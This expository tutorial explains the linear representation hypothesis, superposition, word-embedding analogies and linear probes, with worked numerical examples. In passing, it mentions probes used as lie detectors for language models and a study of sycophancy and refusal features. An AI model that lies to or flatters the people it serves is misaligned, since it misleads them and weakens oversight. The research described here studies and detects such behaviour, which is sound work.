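# Teaching probes, steering vectors and concept erasure from the linear representation hypothesis

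## Activation vectors and the linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks encode features, which are properties of the input such as the language of a text or the gender of a noun, as directions in the vectors of numbers they compute internally. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks work, use the hypothesis to justify simple tools. They fit linear classifiers to a network's internal vectors to detect a feature, add other vectors to them to change it, and project them to remove it.

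In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 1976 study of how people place numbers along an imaginary line, before it took on its current meaning. They counted 2 new machine learning papers using the term in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Northeastern University's course notes, *Week 2*, use the hypothesis as the basis for a lesson on controlling language models, and lecture slides from Stanford University (2026) define it as the claim that a language model's intermediate layers store features linearly.

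### From text to vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, so if "the" is 1, "cat" is 2, "sat" is 3 and "on" is 4, the text "the cat sat on the" becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, 1. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. In its simplest form, a layer multiplies its input by learned weights and then applies a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Given the input (1, 2), a layer with the weights (3, −1) and (−1, 0) computes 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1 and (−1) × 1 + 0 × 2 = −1, and the ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0).

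In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. For example, if the stream at "cat" starts as (1, 0) and the first layer outputs (0.5, 1), the stream becomes (1.5, 1). If the second layer then outputs (−0.5, 2), the stream becomes (1, 3). An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, so (1.5, 1) is the activation at "cat" after layer 1. A twelve-layer model reading five tokens produces 65 of these vectors, including the five starting ones. Each typically has 768 to 12,288 entries, according to Northeastern University.

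The remaining terms come from school geometry, and one example illustrates most of them. Suppose a model with only two numbers per activation processes two English phrases and their French translations. The English phrases produce the activations (0, 1) and (2, 1), and the French translations produce (3, 5) and (5, 5).

The French average is (4, 5) and the English average is (1, 1). Subtracting the English average from the French one gives (3, 4), the mean-difference vector for "is in French". Its length is 5, and dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one in the same direction.

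The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The French activations have dot products of 5.8 and 7.0 with the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the English ones have dot products of 0.8 and 2.0. Any threshold between 2.0 and 5.8 separates the French activations from the English ones.

The projection of a vector onto a direction is the part of the vector that lies along that direction. It equals their dot product times the direction. For the French activation (5, 5), the projection is 7.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a dot product of zero with the French direction. The same operation on the English partner, (2, 1), also leaves (0.8, −0.6), so the phrase and its translation now have identical activations.

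The arithmetic works out exactly because each French vector in this example is its English partner plus (3, 4), whereas real activations are never this regular.

### What the hypothesis claims

The current meaning of the phrase goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from Anthropic and Harvard. They split the claim into two properties. Decomposability means that one can describe an activation in terms of features that make sense independently of each other. Linearity means that each feature has its own direction, and that the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

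activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Here W₁ is the direction for feature 1 and x₁ is how strongly feature 1 is present. For example, the French activation (3, 5) is 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) plus 0.6 × (−0.8, 0.6), so it contains a lot of "French" and a little of whatever feature the perpendicular direction represents.

"Linear" describes only the step from features to activation. Elhage and colleagues stress that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. A network may need several layers to detect that a text is sarcastic, and the hypothesis concerns the format in which it then stores the result.

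*Toy Models of Superposition* argues that networks have reason to represent features linearly because they consist mostly of multiplication by weights. A neuron produces a larger number the more closely its input matches the pattern in its weights, so its output is naturally an amount along a direction. A later layer can read that amount with a single multiplication, whereas it would need several steps to decode a nonlinear code. Separate directions may also help a network generalize from fewer examples. These arguments make linear storage likely for features that the next layer needs, but they give much less reason to expect it for features that the network can decode over several steps. Elhage and colleagues present the claim that nonlinear codes are generally inefficient only as an intuition.

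They also had trouble defining a feature. Their preferred definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they concede is slightly circular. Lee and colleagues use the word for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure in, or change through, the internal vectors. Results depend on which feature researchers choose to test. Their best example comes from Nanda and colleagues (2023), who fitted linear classifiers to the activations of an existing GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Classifiers trained to tell whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, and someone who had tried only these would have reported a failure of linearity. Classifiers trained to tell whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth layer.

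### Superposition

An activation with 768 entries has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but language surely has more than 768 properties worth tracking. One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores more features than the activation has dimensions by using directions that partly overlap.

Three features, A, B and C, fit into two dimensions if their directions point 120 degrees apart, as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) do. When only A is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The false readings for B and C are called interference. A ReLU sets them to zero, which makes the readings exact. When A and B are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so A and B each appear at half their strength.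 When all three are present at strength 1, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn such arrangements on their own. They generated artificial features, each zero with a fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They trained a network to compress the features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and rebuild them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), weighting errors on some features more heavily than others. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most heavily weighted features at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five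 as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a dot product of 0.31, which is positive, so the ReLU alone does not remove that interference, but a negative bias b can. A version of the network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

High-dimensional spaces can fit many more almost perpendicular directions than the plane can, and the number grows exponentially with the dimension. In 768 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.04. It is harder to establish how many of these directions real language models use. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what generalizes from their toy networks. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) still describes the relevant mathematical theorems as suggestive, and the experimental evidence it cites comes from toy settings.

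Course material from Northeastern University illustrates superposition with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and wrongly calls all three nearly orthogonal if sparse. The diagonal is at 45 degrees to each of the others, so a feature at strength 1 along (1, 0) reads as 0.71 of the diagonal feature, and a ReLU won't remove that. Sparsity changes how often features collide, but not the angle between them. Three directions 120 degrees apart are just as easy to draw, and they work because a ReLU removes the negative interference between them.

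### All features, or some

The claim that networks represent features as directions has a weak and a strong form, which differ in how many features they cover. Smith (2024), a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, distinguished them in the post *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses have their own directions, and the strong form is that all of them do, "or the vast majority".

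Lee and colleagues restate the strong form as a claim about all features, where Smith wrote "the vast majority". A single exception refutes a claim about all features, and they list several, including the days of the week, which some language models represent in a circle. Smith's version is harder to refute because one would need to know what share of features are exceptions, and nobody has a count of all features. It isn't even clear how to count them. Smith asks whether "dog" is one feature or a compound of all the breeds.

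Smith's main argument against the strong form is that some of a network's knowledge might not be stored anywhere in particular. A chess program could move its knights correctly because of many small tendencies spread across its weights, with no vector that represents the rule. Smith takes this idea of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If it holds for language models, the strong form fails, and a search for oddly shaped representations, such as circles, would not reveal the failure because there would be no representation to find.

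Smith also separates the hypothesis from the further assumption that every direction has a meaning a person could state. For example, a network that counts the steps of an internal procedure might well represent the count as a direction, even though the count matches nothing in the text.

The weak form has the opposite problem. It claims only that some features are represented linearly, so one good example establishes it and no number of failures can refute it. Smith considers the weak form well supported by experiment, while Lee and colleagues doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis. They can both be right, because the weak form is very probably true but gives a researcher who wants to detect sarcasm in a particular model almost no information about sarcasm or that model. Evidence from one case is also a poor guide to another. Turning "king" into "queen" and finding gender bias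 in a sentence about a nurse are both said to involve gender, but they involve different features, and researchers will have to check both again in next year's model because its activation space will be new.

### A claim that can fail

Lee and colleagues propose that researchers make the hypothesis testable by specifying the model, the location within it, the feature, and the dataset over which the claim should hold, instead of asking whether the hypothesis is true in general.

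The Othello result shows that the choice of feature matters. Location also matters, because directions change. *Representations in Motion* (2026) points out that researchers typically extract a direction at one fixed layer, and it studies how directions transform from layer to layer. It also cites findings that directions change dramatically during a conversation. The dataset matters because a direction found on one set of sentences may not work on sentences phrased differently. The same paper notes this problem for directions that separate true statements from false ones.

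With those four things fixed, Lee and colleagues distinguish two claims that the literature often runs together. They call them formation and use. Formation means that one can read the feature linearly from the activations. In slightly simplified notation, their condition is that there exist weights W and a constant b such that

E[ ℓ( W·a(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε, for inputs x drawn from the dataset.

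Here a(x) is the model's activation for input x at the chosen location, and y(x) is the true value of the feature. W·a(x) + b is a linear guess at that value, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong guess, E takes the average, and ε is the largest average penalty allowed. For a yes-or-no feature with a penalty of 1 for each mistake, the average penalty is the error rate, so ε = 0.05 means at least 95% accuracy. In the French example, W = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −4 give 1.8 and 3.0 for the French phrases and −3.2 and −2.0 for the English ones. All four signs are correct, so the error rate is zero.

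The tolerance ε has to be well below the error of the best constant guess. If only 5% of the texts in the dataset are French, for example, then W = 0 with a negative b labels every text English and is 95% accurate without using the activations.

Use means that the model's later computation depends on the feature. We can test this by editing the activation and checking whether the output changes as it would if the feature were different. Formation does not imply use. In the French example, suppose the rest of the model only takes the activation's dot product with (0.8, −0.6). Adding the mean-difference vector (3, 4) changes that dot product by 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so changing the language this way doesn't affect the model's output, even though we can read the language from the activations without error. Park and colleagues sort the senses of "linear" differently, into subspace, measurement and intervention.

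Something like this may happen in real models. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training, at sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At every size, linear classifiers could read the target features almost perfectly by training step 1,000. Steering the models along those same directions had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. The one isolated positive effect (z = 2.49, in the largest model at step 8,000) is weak evidence, since a set of 48 independent tests would produce at least one result that high by chance about a quarter of the time. A pre-registered repeat on another model family, OLMo-2, found the same pattern, but Xun's own rule graded that result as weak.

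The result supports distinguishing between whether a model forms a feature and whether it uses that feature. It does not prove that the models ignored the features, because the edits tested only the directions that best read them, which may differ from the directions that change them.

### When linear encoding appears

Lee and colleagues found only one paper that set out to measure when linear representations arise. In it, Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, such as the one from France to Paris. They tested whether a single matrix and constant could turn the subject's activation at a middle layer into the object's vector at the final layer, across many pairs. Hernandez and colleagues (2024) had already noticed that this works for countries and capitals but fails for companies and their chief executives, even though the models had learned both relations well.

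Merullo and colleagues tied the difference to how often the subject and object of a relation appeared together in the training text. The more often they did, the more likely a linear map was to exist. In the open models GPT-J and OLMo-7B, linear maps formed consistently once the pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 to 2,000 times. The smaller OLMo-1B needed about 4,400 co-occurrences. The pattern held throughout training. Some relations had a linear map at lower counts too, so high frequency seems closer to a sufficient condition than a necessary one.

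This is a correlation, and Lee and colleagues list as open questions whether frequency causes the linearity and whether it is the only factor. Models also tend to answer frequent relations more accurately, which makes the influences hard to separate, though the company example suggests that learning a relation well is not enough by itself to make it linear. The correlation is awkward for anyone choosing examples for a class, because the standard demonstrations use the relations most likely to be linear. Countries and capitals, for example, are popular partly because everyone knows them, and what everyone knows appears constantly in training text.

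How clearly linear structure appears also depends on depth in the network, in a way that theory does not yet explain. A transformer turns its last activation into next-token probabilities using dot products, and the existing proofs that training favours linear structure apply only to that last layer. Experiments, however, keep finding the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. One study that Lee and colleagues cite, covering features such as sycophancy and refusal in a 28-layer model, got the best results at layer 15. A proof about the last layer is therefore poor support for a method applied at layer 15, though papers do cite it that way.

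Linear structure also takes time to develop during training. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) tracked concept vectors across saved copies of models and found that linear methods captured concepts poorly early on and better later, as the strongest direction accounted for more of the variation. It treats its measures as heuristic signs of when steering will begin to work. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) cautions that studies relying on classifiers assume a change in the classifier's accuracy between saved copies reflects the model acquiring the concept, and that this assumption needs its own support.

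### Four inferences

Suppose that a feature does have a direction. The claim then seems to license four operations, and the French example obeys all of them.

- Compare by subtraction: the difference between two activations that differ only in one feature gives that feature's direction, as (3, 5) − (0, 1) = (3, 4).
- Read by dot product: the dot product of an activation with the direction measures how strongly the feature is present, which here means 5.8 or more for French and 2.0 or less for English.
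- Change by addition: adding a multiple of the direction turns the feature up or down, as (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5) turns an English phrase into its French translation.
- Remove by projection: subtracting the part of the activation that lies along the direction deletes the feature, as when (5, 5) and (2, 1) both become (0.8, −0.6).

They succeed in the example because of how the numbers were chosen. The following sections examine whether they also succeed in trained networks and what else has to be true when they do, starting with subtraction, which researchers tried on word vectors nearly a decade before the hypothesis took its present form.

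## Word-embedding arithmetic, the precursor

A word embedding is a table that gives every word in a vocabulary one vector, which stays the same wherever the word appears. For example, "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The two best-known methods for computing these tables, word2vec and GloVe, both rely on how often words appear near each other in a large body of text.

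Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced word2vec in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). Its skip-gram version trains a small network to predict the words around a given word. Each word has two vectors, a word vector used when it is the given word and a context vector used when it is a neighbour. The dot product of one word's word vector with another's context vector scores how likely the two are to appear together. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) added negative sampling, a simpler training method in which the network learns to give a high score to each real pair from the text and low ones to k random pairs. After training, researchers usually discard the context vectors.

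Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started from a table of counts instead. They counted how often each word k appears within ten words of each word i, giving distant neighbours less weight, and called the result Xᵢₖ. They then fitted vectors so that

wᵢ · cₖ + bᵢ + dₖ ≈ log Xᵢₖ

Here wᵢ is the word vector of i, cₖ is the context vector of k, and bᵢ and dₖ are constants that account for how common each word is. The fit gives less weight to errors on rare pairs, so a pair with a count of 10 gets 0.18 times the weight of one with a count of 100 or more.

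### Solving an analogy

To answer "a is to b as c is to ?", Mikolov and colleagues computed b − a + c and looked for the word with the nearest vector. If the arithmetic is exact, the four vectors form the corners of a parallelogram. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) point out in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* that cognitive scientists had proposed this model of analogy long before.

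Suppose "man" is (1, 1), "woman" is (1, 3), "king" is (6, 2) and "queen" is (7, 4). For "man is to king as woman is to ?", the calculation is king − man + woman = (6, 2) − (1, 1) + (1, 3) = (6, 4). The nearest word is "queen", at a distance of 1, followed by "king" at 2. The answer is correct even though the four points don't quite form a parallelogram, since queen − king is (1, 2) and woman − man is (0, 2).

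The standard test has 19,544 such questions. Some are about people and places ("Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to ?") and others about grammar ("dance is to dancing as fly is to ?"). Only the exact word counts as correct. A skip-gram model with 300 numbers per word scored 53.3% in the original paper. The best GloVe vectors, which Pennington and colleagues trained on 42 billion tokens of web text, scored 75.0%. Neither model was trained on analogies, and guessing from a vocabulary of about two million words would almost never succeed.

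### Why subtraction can work

Pennington and colleagues explained the result with ratios of probabilities. In their text, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" was only 0.085 times as likely. The ratio was 1.36 for "water", relevant to both, and 0.96 for "fashion", relevant to neither. A ratio far from 1 therefore marks a word that distinguishes ice from steam. They designed GloVe so that differences between vectors would encode these ratios, which makes its success less surprising. Word2vec was not designed this way, so its success needs a separate explanation.

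An invented example shows how logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences. Suppose the probability of finding "her" near a word is 0.004 for "man", 0.020 for "woman", 0.002 for "king" and 0.010 for "queen". In both pairs, the probability is five times as high for the female word as for the male word. The probabilities differ by 0.016 in the first pair and 0.008 in the second, but their logarithms differ by log 5, or about 1.61, in both.

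Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, turned this idea into a proof. They began with an earlier result by Levy and Goldberg. If skip-gram with negative sampling fits its data perfectly, then for any word x and any context word w,

x · w_c = log[ p(w | x) / p(w) ] − log k

where x is the word vector, w_c is the context vector of w, and p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x. Subtracting the same equation for another word y removes p(w) and k, which leaves

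(x − y) · w_c = log[ p(w | x) / p(w | y) ].

In the invented example, queen − king and woman − man both have a dot product of 1.61 with the context vector of "her". Suppose the two ratios also match for every other context word. Then the vector (queen − king) − (woman − man) has a dot product of zero with every context vector. The context vectors span the whole space, so no direction is perpendicular to all of them. This vector must therefore be zero, and queen − king equals woman − man. Conversely, equal differences imply equal ratios.

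*Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) derives the arithmetic differently and shows where errors come from. If "king" appears in the same contexts as "man" and "royal" together, its vector is the sum of the vectors for "man" and "royal", plus an error that depends on how independently those two words occur. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that this account lacks systematic evidence from real text.

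Their proof requires a perfect fit, which vectors of a few hundred numbers cannot achieve for a vocabulary of 400,000 words. They argue that the fit is good enough for frequent word pairs, because training penalizes errors on those more heavily. In their experiment, the arithmetic solved 95.4% of analogies about the capitals of well-known countries, whose pairs appeared together a median of 3,436.5 times in Wikipedia, but only 9.2% of those about currencies, where the median was 19. Frequency does not explain everything, since pairs of a city and its state had the highest median, 4,483, yet the arithmetic solved only 74.4% of those analogies.

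These derivations don't explain why the ratios in the text should match in the first place. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason. In its model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, and each attribute multiplies the probability of a context word by its own factor, regardless of the other attributes. The invented numbers for "her" follow this rule. Being feminine multiplies the probability by 5 and being royal multiplies it by 0.5, so "queen" gets 0.004 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.010. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, so each attribute adds its own contribution to a word's vector. With d attributes, the table of logarithms needs no more than d + 1 dimensions, which would explain why fairly short vectors are enough.

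The logarithm makes a large difference. Pennington and colleagues also compressed word counts from a six-billion-token text into 300 dimensions with a standard matrix method. Vectors built from the raw counts solved 7.3% of the analogies, compared with 60.1% for vectors built from the logarithms of the counts.

Korchinski and colleagues also explain an earlier finding that the arithmetic survives when researchers delete the direct evidence for it, such as the co-occurrences of "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". A vocabulary of 256 words built from eight attributes has a co-occurrence table with 65,536 entries, and deleting all pairs that differ only in gender changes just 256 of them. "King" and "queen" still have matching relationships with all the other words. When Korchinski and colleagues made such deletions in real counts from Wikipedia, accuracy barely fell.

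This casts doubt on pair frequency as the explanation. If the arithmetic works even when countries never appear near their capitals, then the rarity of country-currency pairs is probably not why it fails for currencies. The pair count may only reflect how common and unambiguous the words are. The same doubt applies to the link that Merullo and colleagues found between frequency and linear maps in language models.

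Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that their model is a large simplification. It doesn't account for words with several meanings or for attributes that depend on each other in a hierarchy.

### What the test scores hide

The usual procedure excludes a, b and c as answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, objected that rules like this raise the score and make it poor evidence of how the vectors are arranged.

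The earlier example shows why if we move "woman" to (1, 2) and "queen" to (7, 5). Then king − man + woman is (6, 3), and the nearest word is "king", at a distance of 1, while "queen" is 2.2 away. The procedure excludes "king", so it returns "queen", which counts as a success. Yet queen − king is (1, 3) and woman − man is (0, 1), so the first difference is more than three times as long as the second and points in another direction.

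Gender can still be read from these vectors with a linear threshold. The dot products with (−0.2, 1) are 0.8 for "man" and "king", 1.8 for "woman" and 3.6 for "queen", so any threshold between 0.8 and 1.8 separates male from female. The arithmetic fails despite this direction because it also needs gender to shift every word by the same amount, whatever the word's other features are. Northeastern's *Week 4* course notes explain the arithmetic by saying that concepts are linear directions, which is therefore incomplete. Korchinski and colleagues derive the equal shift from their assumption that attributes act independently.

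Linzen also found that the correct answer is sometimes just the nearest neighbour of the third word, according to *Cross-lingual Word Analogies using Linear Transformations between Semantic Spaces* (2018). For "apple is to apples as banana is to ?", a program could ignore the first two words and pick the word closest to "banana". If that word is "bananas", the question does not test the arithmetic.

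The choice of questions matters too. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe scored below 30% on BATS, a larger analogy benchmark that Gladkova and colleagues introduced in 2016. That score and the 75% on the standard test come from separate experiments, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. But the standard test does contain many questions about cities and countries, and Pennington and colleagues used this to explain why vectors trained on Wikipedia did well on it.

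Adding a vector cannot represent some relations, however good the word vectors are. If adding a vector r turned every word into its opposite, then adding it twice would return the original word, so 2r = 0 and every word would have the same vector as its opposite. Addition also fails for relations that map many words to one answer. If adding r turned both "remember" and "rabbit" into their first letter, R, the two words would need identical vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured 55.4% accuracy on the standard test's category of opposites, but its pairs always run from a word to its negated form, as in "likely" to "unlikely", which avoids the contradiction.

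The evidence supports a narrower claim, that difference vectors are similar enough to help find the answer when a relation pairs words one to one and changes their contexts consistently. Capitals are the clearest case. Excluding the three query words from a vocabulary of 100,000 cannot alone produce 95.4% accuracy, but it could hide a systematic error in the length or direction of the difference. Checking whether the differences match requires a test that allows the query words as answers.

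### Arithmetic inside a language model

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, ran such a test on Llama-2-7b, an open language model from Meta. They placed each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and recorded the activation at the word's last token. They then checked whether, for example, Athens − Greece + China was closest to Beijing. They allowed the query words as answers, and wrong answers were often one of these words. But they searched only the words in that task, which is much easier than searching a full vocabulary.

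With unmodified activations, accuracy was 47%. Feucht and colleagues suspected that unrelated information was interfering. A model has to represent the spelling and grammar of "Athens" as well as its meaning, so Athens − Greece contains differences in all three, and most of these differences are irrelevant to capitals.

To isolate the meaning, they used the model's attention heads, which are components that copy information from one token position to another. Each head multiplies the activation it reads by two learned matrices, V and then O, so the product OV determines what the head copies. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht and colleagues had identified heads that copy the meaning of earlier words, called concept induction heads, and others that copy the exact tokens. For the arithmetic, they added up the OV matrices of the 80 strongest concept heads and multiplied every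 activation by the sum:

L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

They then searched for the vector closest to L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China, and accuracy rose to 80%. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model was on the same questions when given five worked examples.

The same procedure with the token-copying heads worked best for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either set of heads, but plural verbs, like "search" and "searches", worked only with the token heads. This makes sense if making a noun plural changes its meaning while making a verb plural mostly satisfies a rule of agreement. Adding up all the heads did worse on most of the standard test's tasks, so the improvement depends on the choice of heads.

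Feucht and colleagues could reduce L to its 256 strongest directions, out of 4,096, without losing accuracy on these tasks, although the full L does not strictly restrict activations to a smaller subspace.

This is better evidence than a high score on the standard test, because the heads came from research on copying and nobody fitted them to make analogies work. However, the evidence comes from only one model, from 2023. The method was also less accurate on some apparently simpler tasks, including turning verbs into their "-ing" forms, and it failed on several relations that probably don't form parallelograms, such as the relation between a park and its location.

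### From words to contexts

Researchers also subtract the vectors of matched pairs in language models. A single pair is unreliable because its difference includes everything else that distinguishes the two words, but averaging over many pairs cancels whatever varies from one pair to the next. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues used the differences between gendered word pairs to reduce bias in word vectors, and later work extends the idea to whole sentences with mean-difference vectors.

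Unlike a fixed table of word vectors, a transformer gives the same word a different activation in every context, which helps with ambiguous words. Currency analogies in Llama-2-7b were much less accurate without the phrase "You will have to pay in", and Feucht and colleagues suggest that words like "real" are hard to recognize as currencies on their own. Word2vec and GloVe store all the meanings of "real" in one vector, and Ethayarajh and colleagues list ambiguity among the reasons why analogies fail. *Lecture 5* (Zhong, 2026), from a course on the science of language models, credits word embeddings with solving this problem, which is true of contextual activations but not of word2vec or GloVe. The drawback is that the difference between two words now depends on the surrounding text, the layer and the token position, all of which a researcher has to choose.

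The co-occurrence explanation only partly applies to transformers. Training word embeddings directly relates the dot products of word vectors to log probabilities. In a transformer, only the last layer has a comparable relationship to log probabilities, so the training objective does not directly determine what the difference between two middle-layer activations means.

With word vectors, there is also no question of whether a model uses the result, because the arithmetic ends when someone looks up the nearest word. In a language model, the remaining layers process an activation further. Even if the model's activations place Athens − Greece + China next to Beijing, it might not write "Beijing" if someone inserted that vector into its computation.

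## Linear probes: reading a concept from activations

A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a feature from a network's activations while the network's weights stay fixed. It applies the idea that a dot product with the right direction measures how strongly a feature is present. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on intermediate layers in 2016. Mueller (2026) dates the method's popularity to 2018 to 2021 in *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, a set of Boston University lecture slides. Safety researchers have since taken it up again as a possible lie detector for language models.

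### Training a probe

Mueller introduces the procedure with the hypothesis that a model's middle layer encodes parts of speech. One runs the sentence "The teacher saw a cat" through the model and takes the middle layer's activation at each word. The five labels are determiner, noun, verb, determiner and noun, and a small classifier learns to predict them from many such sentences. The same steps work for any feature that people can label:

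1. Choose the feature and collect labelled texts, keeping other properties such as length and topic as similar as possible between the groups.
2. Choose a layer and a token position.
3. Run the model on every text and save the activation at that place.
4. Fit a direction to most of the activations.
5. Test it on the rest, and then on texts with a different topic, wording or purpose.

A transformer's activation at one token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "The city of Paris is in France", the activation at "Paris" can't reflect whether the sentence is true, so researchers usually probe a sentence at its last token. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) preferred the full stop to the last word, because activations at the last word sometimes clustered by word, with all the statements ending in "China" grouped together, for example. The best layer is hard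 to guess, so many studies fit a separate probe at each one.

There are two common ways to fit the direction. Logistic regression searches for the vector w that makes the correct labels as probable as possible under

p(a) = σ( w · (a − μ) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here a is the activation, μ is the average of the training activations, and p(a) is the predicted probability that the feature is present. The function σ turns any number into a probability, so σ(0) = 0.5, σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(−2) = 0.12. The penalty for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave the correct label. For a text with the feature, the penalty is 0.13 if p(a) is 0.88 and 2.13 if p(a) is 0.12.

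A mean-difference probe needs no search. It uses the mean-difference vector as its direction:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋ and p(a) = σ( θ · (a − μ) ),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations with and without the feature. In the French example, θ is (3, 4) and μ is (2.5, 3). The French activation (3, 5) gets a score of (0.5, 2) · (3, 4) = 9.5, and the English activation (2, 1) gets −9.5. The probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.0001, but they shouldn't be taken literally, because nothing in the procedure adjusts the length of θ to make them accurate.

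When the test texts resemble the training texts, Marks and Tegmark replace θ with Σ⁻¹θ, where the covariance matrix Σ describes how activations vary within each group. This gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot for reasons other than the concept. Logistic regression makes a similar adjustment for overlapping features, so it often finds a different direction from θ.

Accuracy depends on the threshold, and the best threshold may change on new data. Many studies therefore report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random text with the feature gets a higher score than a random text without it. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

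### Keeping the probe simple

A larger classifier would often be more accurate, but its success would reveal less about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve all the information in the text, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The probe would then be computing the concept itself rather than reading it from the model. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, so the model must already have done most of the computation. A linear probe also matches the linear representation hypothesis, which concerns what a later layer can read with a single multiplication.

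To measure how much a probe can learn on its own, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, using a standard collection of sentences labeled with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by memorizing each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

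| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe also learned nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe learned fewer of the random tags, but still 71.2%, so keeping a probe linear limits memorization without preventing it. Shrinking the hidden layer also reduced memorization, but dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably reduce it.

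Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may score well because a probe can more easily identify the word from it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the control task on the grounds that the best model for it is a pure memorizer. The task always gives "love" the same tag, although in real English the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. High selectivity therefore makes word-by-word memorization an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out other shortcuts, such as a difference in sentence length between the two groups.

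Selectivity remains the usual baseline, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still presents it as one. The review describes the control as giving random labels to inputs, but omits that every occurrence of a word must get the same random label. If each occurrence of "cat" got a new one, no probe could beat chance on held-out sentences, and the control would measure nothing. Memorization is less of a worry when researchers compute a mean-difference direction on one dataset and test it on another. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) also compares such directions with random ones, to check whether a random direction would score as well.

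### The Othello board

A linear probe can also fail when the model encodes the information linearly. The best-known case is the Othello model, which learned the game from lists of moves, without being given the rules or any picture of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from the model's activations while linear probes did poorly, which looked like evidence against linear encoding.

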